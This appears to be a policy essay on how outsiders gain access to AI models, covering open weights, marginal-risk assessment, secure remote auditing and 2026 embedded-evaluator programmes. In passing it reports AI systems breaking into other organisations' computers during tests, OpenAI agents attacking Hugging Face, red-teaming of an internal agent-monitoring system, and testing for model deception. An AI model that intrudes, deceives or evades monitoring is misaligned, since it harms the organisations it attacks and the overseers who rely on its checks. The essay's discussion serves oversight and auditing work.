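An API is only one way to let outsiders use a model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman sorted the options into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman works on policy at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
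| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to publish about the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Larger versions of the model over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app that takes inputs and returns outputs | Midjourney |
| API | Access from their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

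The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit it and the less control the developer keeps. Solaiman found that developers moved towards more closed releases after GPT-2. They mostly opened language models with fewer than six billion parameters and mostly restricted larger ones. She thought caution about powerful models might explain this, but many of the larger models came from big companies, so commercial interests could also explain it.

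On Solaiman's scale, outsiders who can examine a model more deeply can usually also take a copy of it. A developer can allow deeper examination without handing over a copy by running outsiders' experiments on its own machines or bringing evaluators into its offices. If safety is the reason for withholding the weights, these options deserve as much attention as open release.

### Open weights

Two large open models came out in 2022, while GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's API. Meta trained OPT-175B on public datasets compiled by other organisations. The BigScience project built BLOOM in the open, with more than 1,000 researchers in over 30 working groups on topics from the choice of data to the model's carbon footprint. Someone who found a bias in BLOOM could therefore look for its source in the project's records as well as in the weights.

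OpenAI released open-weight language models again in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept its strongest models closed. The release shows that OpenAI did not consider every capable language model too dangerous to publish. It doesn't show whether the company would release the weights of a model that earned most of its revenue.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes benefits of having a model's weights beyond the fact that no provider can retire the model. A hospital can run the model on patients' records without sending the records to the developer. Researchers can also do work that a provider's filters would block. One group needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse each other.

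But a university that can afford API queries may not be able to afford computers big enough to run the model. Solaiman noted that public and industry projects were starting to build shared infrastructure for running models.

A developer worried about losing control of its weights could give them only to approved researchers. Meta did this with LLaMA in early 2023, and the weights soon reached the public. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights, but Solaiman reports that someone leaked them after 12 days. A developer that thinks a model is dangerous therefore can't count on limiting access to approved researchers to prevent a leak, although such limits may still be worthwhile for a less dangerous model.

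Studying open-weight models can't replace auditing API-only ones. Suppose a researcher finds the activations that represent a user's sex in an open-weight model, and shows that suppressing them makes its advice about pay the same for women and men. Her finding explains the difference in that model's advice, but it is only a hypothesis about an API-only model, which has different training data and fine-tuning, and perhaps a filter or a hidden instruction about pay.

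Such a hypothesis would sometimes be right. In the 2020 tests, GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced abusive text at almost the same rate, although GPT-3 was far larger. But InstructGPT and ChatGPT differed sharply in how often they associated Muslims with violence. Since findings don't always carry over between OpenAI's own models, an auditor can't assume they will carry over from Meta's model to OpenAI's.

### How much open weights add to the risk of misuse

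A criminal can use an open-weight model, but he could also use a search engine, a gated model or his own skill. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant question is how much open models add to the harm that would happen anyway, which they call marginal risk. They propose assessing it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the threat already is without open models.
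3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To show that open models pose a marginal risk of email fraud aimed at a particular person, a study would have to show that more fraudulent emails get through, or that more people fall for them. Showing that an open model can write a convincing email is easy but not enough, because fraudsters already write such emails by hand, and mail filters block many of them regardless of who or what wrote them.

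How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a search engine, but less compared with the same model behind an API if people can easily get around the API's safeguards. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model can sometimes remove its safeguards, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

They applied the six steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete analyses. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

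Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves and reached opposite conclusions. The first was using models to find software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, attackers already had other tools for it, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first.

The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent, for which they considered the marginal risk substantial. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and then share the result with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so there is no realistic way to withdraw them. The safety case for API-only access in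 2024 was therefore stronger for image generators than for language models used to look for software flaws.

Some of the paper's contributors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The test doesn't depend on their motives, but it puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a release. If nobody has studied a risk well, the test finds no evidence of it, and released weights can't be recalled if evidence emerges later. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and Shevlane's argument for revocable access is strongest for those dangers. Kapoor and colleagues also say the test can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits.

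Their conclusion about software flaws now looks weaker, because it assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 to give defenders that advantage, but by the company's own account, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up by October. Applying the test in April would probably have shown a considerable marginal risk in publishing Mythos's weights. By October, the marginal risk would have been lower because attackers could already download a similar model.

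The test is therefore stricter for the first developer to publish a dangerous model than for those who follow. Each later developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, even if the releases together have made everyone less safe. Liang and colleagues proposed shared norms partly in response to this kind of problem, since no developer deciding alone is held responsible for the combined risk.

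### Open weights and commercial power

Publishing weights doesn't necessarily weaken the largest companies. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among businesses that build on them. But they cite David Widder and colleagues, who argue that open models are unlikely to do much about the concentrated markets for chips and computing power. A start-up that downloads a model for free still has to rent computers to run it, often from a company that also sells AI models.

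Few organisations can afford to train a model to give away. At cloud prices in February 2024, the 3.3 million hours of processor time that Meta used for its Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million, excluding staff. Solaiman adds that when a large company opens its system, its development still follows that company's interests. Outsiders can change their own copies, but they don't decide what the company trains next or whether it publishes the next model.

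Open weights still remove several of a provider's powers over its customers. People who have downloaded a model can't lose it on three days' notice, as Codex users did, and the developer can't secretly make their copy worse at building other models.

### Deep access without a copy

Under the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described, an auditor writes a program that prompts the model and calculates a result from its activations or gradients. The developer runs the program on its own machines and returns the result. The auditor can submit the program remotely through a research API or work in a secure room on the company's premises.

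Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell a job applicant's sex from an application with the name removed. She prepares 2,000 such applications, half of them from women. Her program records the activations from one layer, trains a probe on 1,500 of the applications and tests it on the other 500. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the activations contain the information, whether or not the model uses it. She needs to take away little more data than that percentage.

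Limiting how much data leaves the building would make stealing the weights this way very slow. An auditor allowed to export 100 megabytes a week would need 7,000 weeks, or about 135 years, to copy GPT-3's 700 gigabytes. Even if she compressed each weight from four bytes to half a byte, she would need about 17 years.

The same limit would hardly affect her honest work, as long as she did the analysis on the developer's machines. GPT-3 has 96 layers that each produce 12,288 numbers for every token, so the activations for one token take up nearly five megabytes, and she could export activations for only about 20 tokens a week. But a simple probe for one layer has roughly 12,288 weights and takes up about 50 kilobytes.

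Small secrets, such as a model's architecture, are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them even if file transfers are limited in size. Running an outsider's code next to the weights also gives attackers another way to reach them. Casper and colleagues therefore proposed combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, so that contracts can prohibit leaks that physical security can't prevent.

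This option addresses most of the safety argument for withholding weights, because the developer keeps the only copy of the model and can stop the work at any time. The cost of staff and computers and the risk of a break-in could justify refusing access to thousands of academics, but would hardly justify refusing it to a few carefully chosen ones.

OpenAI began something close to this in November 2026, when it arranged for Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, to analyse OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire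 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

The Goodfire arrangement suggests that OpenAI considers it safe enough to let selected outsiders study its models' internals. It is a less useful test of independent auditing, because Goodfire's work is meant primarily to help OpenAI improve its models rather than to answer questions an auditor would choose for the public's benefit.

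### What the EU's code of practice asks for

A law or an official code can make access depend less on a company's goodwill. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those classified as a systemic risk under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta declined.

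Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searches for evaluators and finds none. They also agree that, after release, they will give evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, or on hardware they supply.

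API access thus satisfies the code as long as the API offers more than ordinary customers get. But companies still judge who is qualified, and the code deals with dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It would do little to help someone studying whether a chatbot gives women worse advice about pay.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies were under pressure after their systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. At the end of the month, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*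 (2026).

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The company acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

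The choice of Accenture drew criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and the two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025. These ties give Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whether or not this affects its findings. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

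Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and share their conclusions. OpenAI had also given both safety and commercial reasons for keeping GPT-3's weights private.

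OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms vary considerably. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the arrangements at OpenAI. The Anthropic details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI details come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

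| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, their unedited reasoning and selected safety tests |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with approved employees unless OpenAI is involved | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
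| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed | The same, and no results about unreleased models |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the closest to what both chief executives promised. But they exclude the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which would hamper anyone studying its activations layer by layer. They also don't apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, has more limited access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

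Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI said METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but OpenAI itself made the statement about METR.

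Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with employees were essential because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards existed yet for such programmes, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

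Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought its partners credible, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord, whose terms are weaker, and did not mention the pledge. This could mean that OpenAI had quietly abandoned the pledge or was starting small. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

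**Talking to employees.** Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also discourages employees from mentioning problems that leave no written trace.

Employees may have other reasons to keep quiet. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders can't tell which is right. Either way, employees who believe Balesni will be less candid with evaluators.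 According to Reuters, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

METR says it takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Refusing payment avoids one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that offends OpenAI might still lose its access next time. The same worry led the 2021 Stanford report to recommend a neutral board.

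### What the first inside evaluations found

Some of the evaluators have already found things they could not have found through a commercial API. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. Outside customers cannot test that system because it runs inside the company.

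On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. According to NPR, one of METR's reports, about how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development, caused concern in the field and led to calls for regulation. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before its staff moved into the company's offices, so these reviews don't by themselves show how much the closer access contributed.

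An evaluator with deep access can still run out of time. Two METR employees and a colleague from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the reports these agents produced were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

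Access also can't remove some limits on testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about a model outside the situations tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become more variable when evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system, and more variable again when they test several agents together. An evaluator with a permanent desk at OpenAI would see many more situations, but not all of those that customers will create.

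### What ordinary academics gain

Embedded access does little to help most academics directly. The companies choose the evaluators, who come from a handful of specialist organisations and mostly study dangerous abilities, misbehaviour by models and the safeguards against both. A sociologist who studies hiring discrimination can't join Apollo's team to research it, and none of the evaluators' announced tasks would answer her question.

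She may benefit from what the evaluators publish. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, academics will know to trust OpenAI's published scores less. But they can't check Transluce's work when the evidence is confidential. The same problem arose with an earlier assessment of Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the company's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence, but other readers had to rely on METR's judgement and Anthropic's summaries.

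Published tests would help academics more. Solaiman, whose scale of release options treats auditing mainly as a question of access, argued in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If an embedded team discovered which situations make a model deceive people and published the prompts, academics could run them through an ordinary API for a few hundred dollars. They would no longer need to guess what triggers the deception, which was the hardest part of the black-box audits described earlier. But the company might ask the team to keep the prompts private, to stop others from exploiting them or to keep them out of future models' training data.

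To study a model's internal workings, most academics still have to choose between using open-weight models and asking a company for special access. A hosted research service could give them a third option, and a developer that already lets Goodfire analyse its models has done some of the work needed to build one. The service could start with token probabilities or the activations from a single layer, which would be enough for many studies, and an outside board could choose among the applicants. Transluce says it supports efforts to expand access for other researchers, but its agreement with OpenAI covers only Transluce's staff.
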